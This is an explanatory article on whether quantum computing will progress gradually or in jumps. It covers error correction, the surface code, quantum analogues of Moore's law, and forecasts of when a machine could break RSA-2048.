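# Will quantum computers improve in jumps or along a slow, steady curve?

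## Physical qubits, logical qubits and what "non-linear" means

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum systems such as atoms, ions or small superconducting circuits. For a few kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules and factoring very large numbers, it could in principle finish calculations that would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. Today's machines are too small and error-prone for that. Forecasters broadly agree that the machines will improve, but disagree about whether they will do so at a roughly constant rate or leap ahead after years of little visible change. Their dates for a code-breaking machine differ accordingly. In *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, expert surveys centre on 2038 to 2040, while a model of hardware trends centres near 2052.

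### Why one good qubit takes many bad ones

The basic unit of data in a quantum computer is the qubit. Like an ordinary bit, it can hold a 0 or a 1, but it can also hold a blend of the two, called a superposition, which quantum algorithms depend on. A physical qubit is one hardware device that holds such a state. Many types lose their state within a few microseconds, according to *Landscape of Quantum Computing*, a chart that Jaques, a University of Waterloo researcher, updates each year. Each operation, or gate, can also introduce an error. The gate error rate, meaning the chance that one operation on two physical qubits goes wrong, is close to 0.1% on good machines and sometimes 0.01%. Breaking a common form of encryption would take more than a billion gates in a row.

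Qubits are subject to two basic kinds of error. A bit flip swaps 0 and 1, while a phase flip changes how the two parts of the blend combine without changing their proportions. Ordinary computers can guard against flips by keeping several copies of a bit and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits because copying an unknown quantum state is physically impossible, and reading a qubit forces it into a plain 0 or 1, which destroys the blend.

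*Surface codes* (Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues, 2012) explains that a joint measurement on two qubits can show whether they agree without revealing what either one holds. One such measurement compares bit values and another compares phases, and because neither disturbs the other, the machine can repeat both indefinitely. The results stay the same until an error on a qubit changes one of them. An ordinary computer then works out where the error probably occurred and accounts for it in software.

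A logical qubit is a quantum bit stored across many physical qubits in this way, so a fault in one of them does not destroy it. It fails when several errors happen close together in a pattern that leads the computer to make the wrong correction. Error correction requires many physical qubits for each logical one, but in *Beyond NISQ*, Preskill (2025) sees no persuasive argument that commercially useful applications exist without it.

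### Threshold, distance and overhead

Each added physical qubit is also another place for errors to occur, so a larger group makes a logical qubit more reliable only if the gate error rate is below a certain value, called the threshold. Above the threshold, adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit less reliable.

The surface code is the standard error-correcting code for flat chips, where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours on a grid. Its main attraction is that it tolerates relatively high error rates. Fowler and colleagues put its threshold as high as about 1%, compared with roughly 0.002% for two older codes on the same kind of layout.

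Code distance, written d, is a measure of how many simultaneous errors a code can withstand. A surface-code logical qubit of distance d needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits, which comes to 17 at distance 3, 49 at distance 5 and 97 at distance 7. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, give the approximate relation between distance and reliability:

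ε ∝ (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

Here ε is the logical error rate per round of checks, p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold. Each increase of two in distance cuts the logical error rate tenfold if the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, but only halves it if the physical error rate is half the threshold.

Doubling the distance takes about four times as many physical qubits and roughly doubles the exponent. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, therefore gives the rule of thumb that quadrupling the physical qubits squares the logical error rate. *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) starts from an error rate of 0.1% per round, about the best surface-code result of 2024. One quadrupling lowers that to 0.0001%, and a second lowers it to 0.0000000001%. The half-life of the stored qubit rises from about 300 microseconds to 300 milliseconds, and then to three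 days.

The rule is rough, and it underestimates how many physical qubits are needed with hardware of that grade because it ignores a constant factor in the formula. The logical qubit that Google Quantum AI built in 2024 had distance 7, used 101 physical qubits (including four for removing a particular kind of fault) and erred in 0.143% of rounds. Each increase of two in distance cut its error rate by a factor of 2.14. At that pace, the error rate would fall to 0.0001% at distance 27, which takes 1,457 physical qubits, about fourteen times the original number rather than the four times given by the rule. The error rate still falls exponentially as distance increases, but how steeply depends on how far the physical qubits' error rate is below the threshold.

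Overhead is the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit, including those that support its operations. These supporting qubits can make up most of the total. A fault-tolerant machine, which keeps errors in check while it computes, consumes magic states. These are quantum states specially prepared for operations that the machine's code cannot do efficiently. In the 2012 design by Fowler and colleagues, preparing them took up more than nine-tenths of the machine.

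Overhead also varies. The same 2012 paper puts it at 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits for a reasonably reliable logical qubit, and Jaques uses roughly 1,000 for long calculations on the surface code. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), a plan from US Department of Energy laboratories, cites more recent designs with overheads from 72 to 584. The figure is extremely sensitive to the quality of the physical qubits. The lowest overheads come from high-rate codes, which pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical qubits but usually require long-range connections that a surface-code chip doesn't need.

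### The yardstick

Forecasters usually measure a large quantum computer against RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard that is safe only as long as nobody can factor a number 2,048 binary digits long. Ordinary computers have factored such numbers up to 829 binary digits long. In *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing*, Buchs and colleagues (2025) expect 2,048 to be beyond even future supercomputers unless algorithms improve substantially, so a quantum computer that succeeded would clearly be outperforming them. Tracking progress towards RSA-2048 is also useful because, as Gidney (2025) notes in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, anyone planning the move to quantum-safe encryption needs to know what resources an attack would require.

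Shaw's *Q-Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface* calls the focus on RSA-2048 "materially misguided" because ECC-256, an encryption standard common on the internet and in cryptocurrencies, now looks vulnerable much earlier. But RSA-2048 has a longer record, which helps in judging the shape of progress. Gidney plotted estimates for it going back to 2012, all based on comparable physical assumptions. The yearly expert survey behind the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* also uses RSA-2048, asking about a machine that could break it in 24 hours.

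### Two curves

The gap between existing machines and that target can shrink because the machines improve or because the target drops, and people who argue about "progress in quantum computing" often don't say which they mean.

One rising curve shows what quantum computers can do. Bennink and colleagues put the state of the art at about 5,000 operations on about 100 physical qubits. Their "moderately optimistic" projection is that the best platform at any given time will have 1–10 logical qubits in 2026 and 1,000–2,000 in 2031–33.

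The other curve shows what a task requires. It is drawn from resource estimates, which are published calculations of how many physical qubits and how much time the task would need under stated hardware assumptions. For leading problems, these estimates have fallen for 30 years as researchers improved the algorithms, error-correcting codes and layouts.

*Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (Camps, Rrapaj and colleagues, 2025) compares the quantum resources needed for problems in chemistry, materials and particle physics with the hardware companies plan to build. It collects more than 140 resource estimates and finds that the requirements are falling. It also combines the public plans of ten companies, all of which predict exponential growth in performance, by up to nine orders of magnitude within a decade. On those figures, the requirements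 and the hardware's capabilities overlap substantially in five to ten years. The resource estimates are calculations already done on paper, but the hardware figures are only what companies say they will build.

Both curves narrow the same gap, so progress on one can be converted into progress on the other. When a new estimate in 2025 cut the physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by a factor of 20, Jaques calculated that this saved 4.3 doublings of hardware, as much as if someone had built a 2,100-qubit device that year. That is a fair measure of the change in the gap, but the new estimate didn't improve any machine. A forecaster who said that quantum computing had jumped forward in 2025 and another who said that hardware was improving slowly could both have been right.

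The opposite simplification is to let only the hardware improve. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) extrapolated qubit counts and gate error rates, but kept the requirement fixed at about 4,100 logical qubits and assumed the surface code throughout.

### What "non-linear" can mean

Hardly anyone in this debate expects a straight line, so calling progress "non-linear" settles little. The word can refer to at least three things.

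The mildest sense of "non-linear" is exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles in a fixed time. Suppose a machine has 100 physical qubits and the number doubles every two years. It reaches 3,200 after ten years, about 100,000 after twenty and a million after roughly twenty-seven. Nearly all the qubits are added near the end, but the percentage growth rate never changes, so the growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. People who predict "steady" progress generally mean this kind of growth.

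Growth can also be faster than exponential, which means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Gidney has a simple model of how this could happen. It uses the repetition code, which protects against only one of the two kinds of error. The lifetime L of the protected bit is

L = C × λ^q

where C is a constant, q is the number of physical qubits and λ depends on their quality. Let λ stay at 2 while q doubles every year, from one qubit to two, four and so on. After one year λ^q is 4, and in the following years it is 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than four billion. On an ordinary chart that looks like a long lull and then a wall, although the number of qubits has done nothing stranger than double each year. The surface code has the same pattern in slower motion, because its distance grows only with the square root of the number of physical qubits.

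A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases, measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the old trend the advance arrived. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If a new device now raises it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

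Whether progress counts as a jump depends heavily on the trend it is compared with. Against a linear or exponential trend, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. Against a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate rises as the ships get bigger, it shows none. Similarly, the surge in logical qubits in Gidney's model would look like an enormous discontinuity to somebody who had fitted an exponential to the lull before it, even though the model predicts it. The choice of metric also matters, since a chart of physical qubits over the same years would show no surge.

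### The two views

People who expect slow, steady progress extrapolate from machines that have already been built. They fit a constant percentage rate of growth to the best qubit counts and gate error rates so far, and assume it will continue, perhaps at a pace below Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sevilla and Riedel consider even this generous, because it assumes decades of exponential growth and ignores the difficulty of improving the number and quality of qubits together. They used their model to estimate a less than 5% chance of a machine able to break RSA-2048 before 2039. They accept that it could come sooner, but say that anyone who predicts this should acknowledge that they are assuming faster progress than the trend. In their reading, expert opinion suggests, if anything, slower progress, especially in gate error rates.

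Those who expect sudden gains think that past records are a poor guide, because until recently physical qubits were not good enough for error correction to help. Once their error rates are below the threshold, adding more physical qubits multiplies the reliability of the logical qubit. Gidney predicted in December 2025 that qubit quality would stop being a barrier within five years, though he expected pauses whenever a neglected source of error, such as cosmic rays, limits progress until engineers deal with it. Those who expect sudden gains also argue that a single innovation can cut the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit, so that the same hardware yields many more logical qubits. Jaques, a self-described sceptic about fast progress, reckons that one family of high-rate codes could reduce that number about tenfold, if somebody can build the longer connections that those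 codes require.

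## Moore's law and the laws proposed for quantum computers

People who expect steady progress in quantum computing usually compare it to Moore's law, and several people have proposed quantum versions of that law. The comparison needs some care because Gordon Moore made a precise claim, which he revised once, about an industry that earned money from its product at every stage.

### What Moore counted

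In 1965 Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a short article for the magazine *Electronics* about how many components, such as transistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. That number had doubled roughly every year, and he expected it to keep doing so for at least ten more years, reaching about 65,000 by 1975. According to Ezratty (2023), in *Is there a “Moore's law” for quantum computing?*, he was extrapolating from only five data points.

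In 1975 Moore revised the forecast to a doubling every year until about 1980 and every two years after that. "Moore's law" now usually refers to this slower rate. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was talking about chip performance, not the number of transistors.

These doubling times sound similar, but they lead to very different places:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth per decade | Time to go from 100 to a million |
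|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold | 13 years |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 20 years |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | 27 years |
| 3 years | 26% | 10-fold | 40 years |
| 5 years | 15% | 4-fold | 66 years |

Progress is "shallower than Moore's law" if the doubling time is longer than two years. It can be shallower and still be exponential.

### The money behind the doublings

The US National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) attributes the doubling of transistor counts, which no law of physics requires, to a "virtuous cycle" in the chip business. A manufacturer prints all the transistors on a chip at the same time, so the cost depends on the chip's area, not on the number of transistors. Fitting in more transistors therefore makes each one cheaper. People find new uses for cheaper chips (the report's example is an electronic lock replacing a key), sales rise, and the manufacturer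 spends part of the revenue on the next improvement.

That next improvement is harder because the easy ones are gone, so exponential progress in chips took exponentially growing spending. The cost of a new chip factory has doubled about every four years. The industry could afford this because its revenue grew more than a thousandfold in fifty years, and it kept spending a roughly constant share of that revenue on research and development.

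The committee also describes gallium arsenide, a technology that never got the cycle started. Its transistors can outperform silicon ones, and by the mid-1970s many groups were trying to build chips from them. But the groups needed better manufacturing to win sales from silicon, which kept improving, and they couldn't fund that manufacturing without good sales. General-purpose gallium arsenide chips never became competitive.

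Even for silicon, the part of Moore's law about falling costs has weakened. Stanford (2025), in a review of the semiconductor industry, shows the cost per transistor levelling off from around 2012, although Ezratty notes that the number of transistors per chip was still growing steadily after 2020.

Quantum computing had no such cycle when the National Academies committee assessed it in 2018, and investment was largely speculative. The committee thought a cycle could start if someone found a commercial use for the small, noisy machines expected in the early 2020s, or if a major breakthrough allowed much better ones. Otherwise, governments might keep the field going, but their funding was less likely to grow quickly and could flatten or shrink. The committee expected the critical period to begin around the early 2020s, when existing funding would come up for renewal.

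By 2023, according to Ezratty's summary of his paper, quantum computers had not passed "the threshold of real utility", so the economic drive behind Moore's law was missing. They still attracted funding, and Ezratty counted at least $15 billion from governments and about $7 billion in venture capital. The committee seems to have been right that the cycle was missing but, at least so far, too worried about the consequences. But investors' hopes are a less dependable source of growth than chip sales, because a better quantum computer doesn't automatically bring in more money to build the next one.

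Transistors improved largely by shrinking, which many qubits can't do. A superconducting qubit is several millimetres wide, mainly because the size of its readout circuit depends on the wavelength of the microwaves it uses. IBM's 433-qubit chip was already larger than most ordinary processors. Silicon qubits are far smaller, at about 100 nanometres, and could in theory benefit from existing chip factories. But Ezratty reports that one production cycle for them can take more than 18 months, compared with about a month for a superconducting chip, so researchers learn from their mistakes more slowly.

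### Rose's law: the number of qubits

Geordie Rose, a co-founder of D-Wave, proposed the first such law for quantum computers in 2003. He predicted that the number of physical qubits on a chip would double about every 18 months. The investor Steve Jurvetson named this prediction Rose's law.

The prediction held up well for D-Wave itself. The company had a 4-qubit prototype in 2007, a 128-qubit product in 2012 and a 5,000-qubit machine in 2020, a doubling every 15 months. Ezratty found that growth nearly stalled after that. The successor D-Wave was planning in 2023 was to have about 7,000 qubits, an increase of half a doubling.

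D-Wave's main machines are quantum annealers, which settle towards a good solution to an optimisation problem rather than running a sequence of gates. Their qubits aren't comparable with those in the machines that could run the RSA-2048 calculation. By 2018, according to the National Academies, researchers had responded to each of D-Wave's initial speedups by finding a better method for ordinary computers. A thousandfold increase in qubits had not produced a clear advantage.

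Among companies building gate-based machines, IBM went from one qubit in 2015 to 433 in 2022, well ahead of Rose's law. Google and IonQ did not keep up. Google announced a 72-qubit chip in 2018, used one with 53 qubits for its best-known experiment in 2019, and returned to 72 in 2022. IonQ, which builds computers from trapped ions, stayed at roughly 20 to 32 qubits for several years.

The qubit counts of the leading processors then fell. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the most advanced processors available, of which IBM's had 156 qubits and Google's had 105. IBM's plans in 2023 already included a 133-qubit chip with a gate error rate of 0.1%, alongside larger chips with worse qubits, so the lower counts were not a step backwards.

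*How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* (2024) recalls that, after Google's 2019 experiment, some in the industry hoped machines would grow from about 50 qubits to a million by the end of the decade. That would take a doubling roughly every nine months. The paper finds far slower growth among machines of reasonably consistent quality, speed and connectivity, and it warns that the difficulties beyond 1,000 qubits could slow growth further. Rose's law described one company's annealers until 2020 but has not described the field as a whole.

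### Schoelkopf's law: how long a qubit lasts

Schoelkopf's law, named after the Yale physicist Robert Schoelkopf, is about the quality of qubits. It holds that the coherence time of superconducting qubits, roughly how long they keep their state, increases tenfold every three years. That is a doubling about every 11 months, much faster than Moore's law.

The proposed law for qubit lifetimes has come closer to holding than Rose's law. Ezratty reports that the best lifetimes rose from a few nanoseconds to more than a millisecond in about two decades, an increase of five or six orders of magnitude. The law would predict an increase of between six and seven.

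The rate of improvement depends on which qubit lifetime is measured. In *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments*, Le Régent (2025) fitted trends to experiments going back to 1999. For superconducting circuits, the time before a 1 decays into a 0 doubled every 1.0 years, close to Schoelkopf's rate. The time a qubit keeps the phase of its blend of 0 and 1 doubled only every 1.9 years, or tenfold in a little over six years. A computation needs both lifetimes to be long enough. The fits also combine quite different designs, which may each have improved differently.

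Most record qubit lifetimes come from laboratory devices with only a few qubits. Ezratty compared a record of 1.48 milliseconds, set in 2021 at the University of Maryland, with 300 microseconds on IBM's 127-qubit Sherbrooke chip. He thought lifetimes had levelled off in the couple of years before 2023, particularly in commercial machines, while gate speed and accuracy kept improving.

### Neven's law: computing power

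The boldest claim came in 2019 from Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum computing laboratory. He said that the power of quantum computers was growing doubly exponentially relative to ordinary ones, which means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. According to an article in The Conversation, today's laptops would have existed by 1975 if ordinary computers had improved like that.

In Neven's argument, one exponential compounds another. Google's engineers were reducing errors at an exponential rate, which let them build larger processors. Each added qubit doubles how many numbers an ordinary computer must track to simulate the processor by brute force. The physicist Jonathan Dowling had made much the same argument in a 2013 book.

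The Conversation's article points out that Neven relied on a handful of Google's own prototypes over a year or less, and that many other curves would fit so few points. Ezratty also objects to the reasoning, because a quantum computer that is hard to imitate is not necessarily fast at something useful. Only a few quantum algorithms give an exponential speedup, and error correction adds overhead to those.

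The apparent rate of progress depends on the unit of measurement. Quantum volume, for example, is 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the largest square computation (n qubits for n steps) that a machine can run reliably. In Ezratty's table, the machines of Honeywell and its successor Quantinuum went from n = 6 in 2020 to n = 15 in 2023. Their quantum volume rose from 64 to 32,768, doubling every four months, while n doubled only every 2.3 years.

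Proctor and colleagues provide a better test because their benchmark has no built-in exponential. It counts the operations in the largest computation, within a range of realistic shapes, that a machine completes successfully. Using older quantum volume data, they estimated scores for machines going back to 2018 and fitted plain exponentials, with doubling times of 1.4 years for Quantinuum and 2.1 years for IBM. This growth is much slower than what people usually associate with Neven's law.

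Both descriptions can be true. If the number of qubits in a successful computation grows exponentially, the computation needed to simulate it by brute force grows doubly exponentially. Neven's law may therefore describe fairly well how quickly quantum computers become hard to simulate, but it is a poor guide to when they will do useful work. It also differs from the double exponential in Gidney's model, which concerns the lifetime of a bit protected by error correction.

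### Ezratty's answer in 2023

Ezratty's March 2023 paper is still useful on whether quantum computing has a Moore's law, though parts of it are now out of date. His answer was "yes and no". Chip makers could follow one number because transistors rarely made errors, but quantum engineers have to increase the number of qubits while also improving their error rates, lifetimes and connections. Progress on one of these often gets in the way of another.

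At the time, gate error rates on commercial machines were mostly around 1%. Qubit counts were rising faster than quality, so most large gate-based chips were of little use. Ezratty considered exponential improvement in error rates "very unsure", and he thought everything else depended on it.

He was more hopeful about the equipment around the qubits, such as control electronics, cabling and lasers. He thought it might follow something like Moore's law if a large enough market developed. Control electronics could use up to 100 watts per qubit, and he wanted that reduced to a few milliwatts. He cited a design for a machine that would break RSA-2048 using only 40 kilowatts, but it relied on at least five separate exponential advances. He also thought breakthroughs in qubit types or error correction were possible, and called progress in the field "more chaotic" than in chips.

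Some of Ezratty's numbers are out of date. He used an estimate of 22 million physical qubits to break RSA-2048, before the estimate was cut twentyfold in 2025, and he wrote before Google's surface-code result of 2024. His overall judgement has changed less. In *back from the q2b santa clara 2025*, written after an industry conference, he described noisy machines as "not dead yet" and fault-tolerant ones as "not yet alive".

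### How the choice of measure changes the slope

In 2019 the National Academies committee proposed two measures to replace the raw number of qubits. For early machines, it suggested tracking how long the number of physical qubits took to double at a constant average error rate. Historically that had taken more than two years, although superconducting machines might have moved to yearly doubling after 2016. The committee recommended that forecasters switch to counting logical qubits of a fixed reliability once error correction worked. It expected that number to double faster, because better physical qubits and better codes both reduce the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit.

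The formulas for the surface code show how much faster. Suppose a machine starts with 100,000 physical qubits whose error rate is half the threshold. Every two years the number of qubits doubles and the error rate halves. Each logical qubit must err no more than about once in a trillion rounds (ignoring the constant factor in the formula and the extra qubits needed for computation):

| Year | Physical qubits | Error rate as a share of the threshold | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical qubits |
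|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1/2 | 12,481 | 8 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 1/4 | 3,041 | 65 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 1/8 | 1,457 | 274 |
| 6 | 800,000 | 1/16 | 721 | 1,109 |

The number of physical qubits follows Moore's law exactly and grows eightfold in six years. The number of logical qubits grows about 140-fold in the same period, doubling every ten months on average. The biggest gain comes at the start, when the error rate moves away from the threshold.

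The example depends on size and quality improving in the same machine, and often they don't. A forecast that combines the record for size with the record for accuracy therefore starts from a machine that nobody has built. In 2018 the error rates of 20-qubit machines were about ten times those of two-qubit devices, which put the larger machines roughly seven years behind. Among computers made from neutral atoms, the largest systems still usually don't have the most accurate gates, according to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (Menssen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

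The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of technologies. Le Régent finds that the number of qubits grows slowest in trapped-ion machines among the main types, with a doubling time of 5.0 years, against 2.6 for superconducting circuits and 1.4 for neutral atoms. That is far slower than Moore's law. Yet on Proctor and colleagues' benchmark, which counts the operations a machine can complete, Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines improved faster than both IBM's superconducting ones and Moore's law.

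## The case for slow and steady progress

The main statistical argument for slow progress comes from a model Sevilla and Riedel published in 2020. They combined the number of physical qubits and the gate error rate into one index, the number of generalized logical qubits. This is roughly how many logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code, and it can be a fraction. A machine that scores 0.01 has about a hundredth of the physical qubits it would need for one good logical qubit.

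Counting fractions of a logical qubit makes a forecast possible. No machine had a working surface-code logical qubit by 2020, so a count of whole logical qubits would have been zero for every year on record, leaving no trend to extend.

### How the index works

The formula comes from two properties of the surface code. In the layout that Sevilla and Riedel use, a logical qubit of distance d takes (2d − 1)² physical qubits. Its error rate is approximately

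p_L ≈ √10 × p_P × (p_P / p_th)^((d − 1)/2)

where p_P is the gate error rate of the physical qubits and p_th is the threshold, which they put at 1%. They set the target for p_L at 10⁻¹⁸, or one error in a billion billion operations, which is low enough for a computation of about a trillion steps. Solving for d and putting the result into (2d − 1)² gives the overhead:

physical qubits per logical qubit = [4 × log(√10 × p_P / p_L) / log(p_th / p_P) + 1]²

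A machine's score is its number of physical qubits divided by this overhead.

At a gate error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first logarithm (in base 10) is 15.5 and the second is 1. The overhead is then (4 × 15.5 + 1)², or 63², which is 3,969. At 1 in 10,000, the logarithms are 14.5 and 2, and the overhead is 30², or 900. The last column below multiplies the overhead by 4,100, the number of logical qubits that the model requires for RSA-2048:

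| Gate error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 46,800 | 192 million |
| 0.1% | 3,969 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |
| 0.001% | 361 | 1.5 million |

Cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% reduces the overhead nearly twelvefold. Cutting it to 0.01% reduces the overhead only another 4.4-fold, and cutting it to 0.001% a further 2.5-fold. Better gates therefore help much more near the threshold than further below it, where progress depends mainly on building more qubits.

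The model's formula includes the exponential benefit of error correction, which people who expect sudden gains emphasise. But under the model, even a machine with very good gates needs more than a million physical qubits, so this benefit isn't enough to bring the target close.

Two of the formula's simplifications make the overhead too high. Its layout uses about twice as many physical qubits as the 2d² − 1 of Google's design, and its target error rate is strict. Relaxing that target a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹⁵, would reduce the overhead from 3,969 to 2,601 physical qubits per logical qubit. The formula also leaves out the physical qubits that prepare magic states, which makes the overhead too low. Its total of 16 million physical qubits at a physical error rate of 0.1% is fairly close to 20 million, the leading detailed estimate for RSA-2048 at the time.

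### From records to dates

Sevilla and Riedel collected 52 machines that researchers and companies had announced between 2003 and the first half of 2020. Only 40 had a reported gate error rate, and only 12 had one below the threshold, where the index starts to apply. Those 12 were too few to extrapolate from directly, and they were so close to the threshold that a small difference in error rate greatly changed the score.

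Sevilla and Riedel therefore extrapolated the number of qubits and the error rate separately, then put both results into the formula. They used data on 39 superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020, because superconducting circuits had the most data and were considered the most promising technology. For each quantity, they kept only record-setting results and fitted a constant percentage rate of improvement to them.

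Using only records makes sense for a forecast of the best machines, since many laboratories build small devices to study something else. According to Sevilla and Riedel's fit to all technologies, a typical machine of 2020 had nine qubits and an error rate of 2%, while Google had already used 53 qubits in a single experiment. But using only records leaves little data, typically 11 records for the number of qubits and six for the error rate. To see how much the answer depended on particular machines, Sevilla and Riedel drew random samples from the 39 machines, allowing repeats, and redid the calculation 1,000 times.

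The results were:

| Milestone | Score | 90% range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fault tolerance | 1 | early 2026 to early 2033 | early 2030 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 4,100 | mid-2039 to mid-2058 | early 2050 |

The first of these ranges started only in 2026, so new machines are just beginning to test it. Experts were more optimistic at the time. In a 2019 survey, half thought a machine able to break RSA-2048 was likely or highly likely by 2035.

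A late forecast can still imply fast growth. The best machine of 2019 scored about 0.006, so a score of 4,100 in 2050 would be an increase of about 650,000-fold. The score would have to double every 19 months on average, which is faster than Moore's law. Even reaching the target in 2058, the late end of the range, would require a doubling about every two years. The forecast is late mainly because the machines of 2019 were so far from the target.

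The 90% ranges understate the uncertainty because they show how the fitted lines vary with the choice of machines, but leave out the chance that growth speeds up, slows down or jumps. Sevilla and Riedel say the ranges do not exactly match their own beliefs about when the milestones will arrive.

The forecast also depends heavily on which machines go into the fit. Including all the superconducting machines instead of only the record holders makes the dates much later. Starting the data in 2014, when superconducting machines with more than two qubits appeared, makes them substantially earlier. Progress may have sped up after 2014, or the shorter record may be noisier. Sevilla and Riedel said this sensitivity reduced their confidence in the main model.

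They also tested the method by fitting it to data up to a certain year and predicting the records that followed. Nine of the ten records fell inside the predicted 90% range, which is the share it should contain. But those predictions covered only one to four years ahead, and the RSA-2048 forecast covers about thirty.

### Why the model may still be too fast

Sevilla and Riedel call their model optimistic for three reasons. They extrapolate from the best results rather than typical ones. They leave out the trade-off between the number and quality of qubits, as well as differences in how the qubits connect. They also assume that exponential improvement will continue for decades.

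Records are an optimistic starting point because not every part of a large machine can match them. *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* notes that research groups tend to report the best quality their approach has achieved, but a whole system's performance usually depends on its average and worst components.

The trade-off is harder to establish because newer machines tend to have both more qubits and lower error rates. Sevilla and Riedel therefore adjusted for each machine's date. Among the 40 machines with data on both, those with more qubits than usual for their time tended to have worse error rates. The covariance between the logarithms of the two quantities, which is positive when they rise together, had a 90% range of 0.13 to 0.76. Their central estimates imply that a machine with twice the usual number of qubits had an error rate about 50% higher than usual.

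The evidence for a trade-off is much weaker for superconducting machines alone. The range is −0.11 to 0.48, which includes zero, and the confidence that a trade-off exists falls from 98.8% to 84.5%. The forecast covers only superconducting machines, so this second reason for calling it optimistic is weaker than it appears in the full data. IBM's later move to smaller chips with better gates gives this reason some support.

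The assumption about continued growth is most doubtful for gate error rates. An error rate describes a single operation, and each further improvement to that operation may be harder than the last. Once the error rate is comfortably below the threshold, engineers may also gain more logical qubits by adding physical qubits than by reducing errors further. Menssen and colleagues expect that gate improvements in neutral-atom machines could slow for similar reasons. If error rates stalled at 0.1%, breaking RSA-2048 would still take 16 million physical qubits in the model, instead of 3.7 million at 0.01%. Making up the difference would take a little over two extra doublings of the number of physical qubits.

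### Jaques's arithmetic

A simpler argument for slow progress comes from the charts that Jaques has drawn since 2021. They plot the leading machines by number of physical qubits and error rate, both on logarithmic scales, and mark what a machine would need to break various kinds of encryption. Jaques includes only demonstrated results, not promises. He usually uses the worst error rate he can find, so that a machine can't get a good position by excelling in one respect while doing terribly in another.

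Jaques describes a possible "dead zone" between today's quantum computers and ones that could break encryption. A machine in this zone might have tens of thousands of physical qubits but only a few dozen logical ones. Ordinary computers can efficiently simulate up to about 40 qubits, so a machine with fewer logical qubits than that can't do anything useful with them. Jaques has wondered whether the field can earn enough to cover its costs while it crosses this gap. That is also a reason to doubt that the virtuous cycle behind Moore's law will start soon.

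In a talk to cryptographers, *Expected and Unexpected Developments in Quantum Computing*, Jaques (2025) worked out when "business as usual" would lead to a machine that could break RSA-2048. He assumed superconducting qubits, an error rate that levels off at about 0.1%, and a requirement of 20 million physical qubits. He also assumed that engineers would solve other problems as they came up, including cooling that many qubits and processing more than 100 gigabytes of error data a second.

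Google had 72 qubits in 2022 and 105 in 2024, an increase of 45% in two years. At that pace, quantum computers would break RSA-2048 encryption in 2088. If the number of qubits instead doubled every 18 months, they would do so in 2052.

If qubit counts keep growing at that rate, the target will be reached in 2088, but two machines are a poor basis for a trend. Jaques also credited Google with improving many other things in those two years, and the qubit count doesn't reflect them. In 2022 Google's logical qubit had more errors than the physical qubits it was made of. In 2024 it performed better than any single physical qubit, and Google kept the error correction running for about a million rounds while decoding the errors in real time.

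The 18-month scenario also shows how steady hardware progress could lead to a sudden change in what quantum computers are good for. In Jaques's timeline, quantum computers can factor 77 in 2032. In 2044 they solve chemistry problems that ordinary computers can't, in 2049 they break the ordinary computers' factoring record, and only three years later they break RSA-2048. The number of qubits grows at the same percentage rate throughout, but someone waiting for impressive factoring results would see almost nothing for 25 years and then a sudden breakthrough.

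Jaques applied the same distinction to Google's 2024 result. He was excited by it, but in that year's edition of his chart, *Landscape of Quantum Computing in 2024*, he judged that the field was about where he would have expected, and "maybe a bit late". The route to a 20-million-qubit machine already required every step Google had demonstrated. He compared the result to the yearly increases in transistor density, which are impressive and also routine. Google's machine still had a burst of correlated errors about once an hour, so he thought that even a version 200,000 times larger could not break RSA-2048.

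A first demonstration can make headlines even if it arrives on schedule. It is evidence for a jump only if it arrives earlier than the steady trend predicted or makes later steps easier than expected.

### Other extrapolations

Several other forecasts that extrapolate from past hardware trends also point to the middle of the century. Weinstein and Rodenburg (2025), researchers at the American non-profit MITRE, charted the records for quantum volume from 2016 to 2024. The records lie close to a straight line on their chart, and extending it gives a machine able to break RSA-2048 in about 2055–2060. They also drew a steeper line, which reaches such a machine by 2035, to reflect the view of optimists who think that error correction will speed up progress. They call that line notional, and add that progress could also slow if logical qubits prove hard to connect and control.

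Quantum volume is a doubtful guide over such a distance. It weights the number of qubits and the number of steps equally, but Weinstein and Rodenburg point out that breaking RSA-2048 takes only a few thousand perfect qubits but about a trillion gates.

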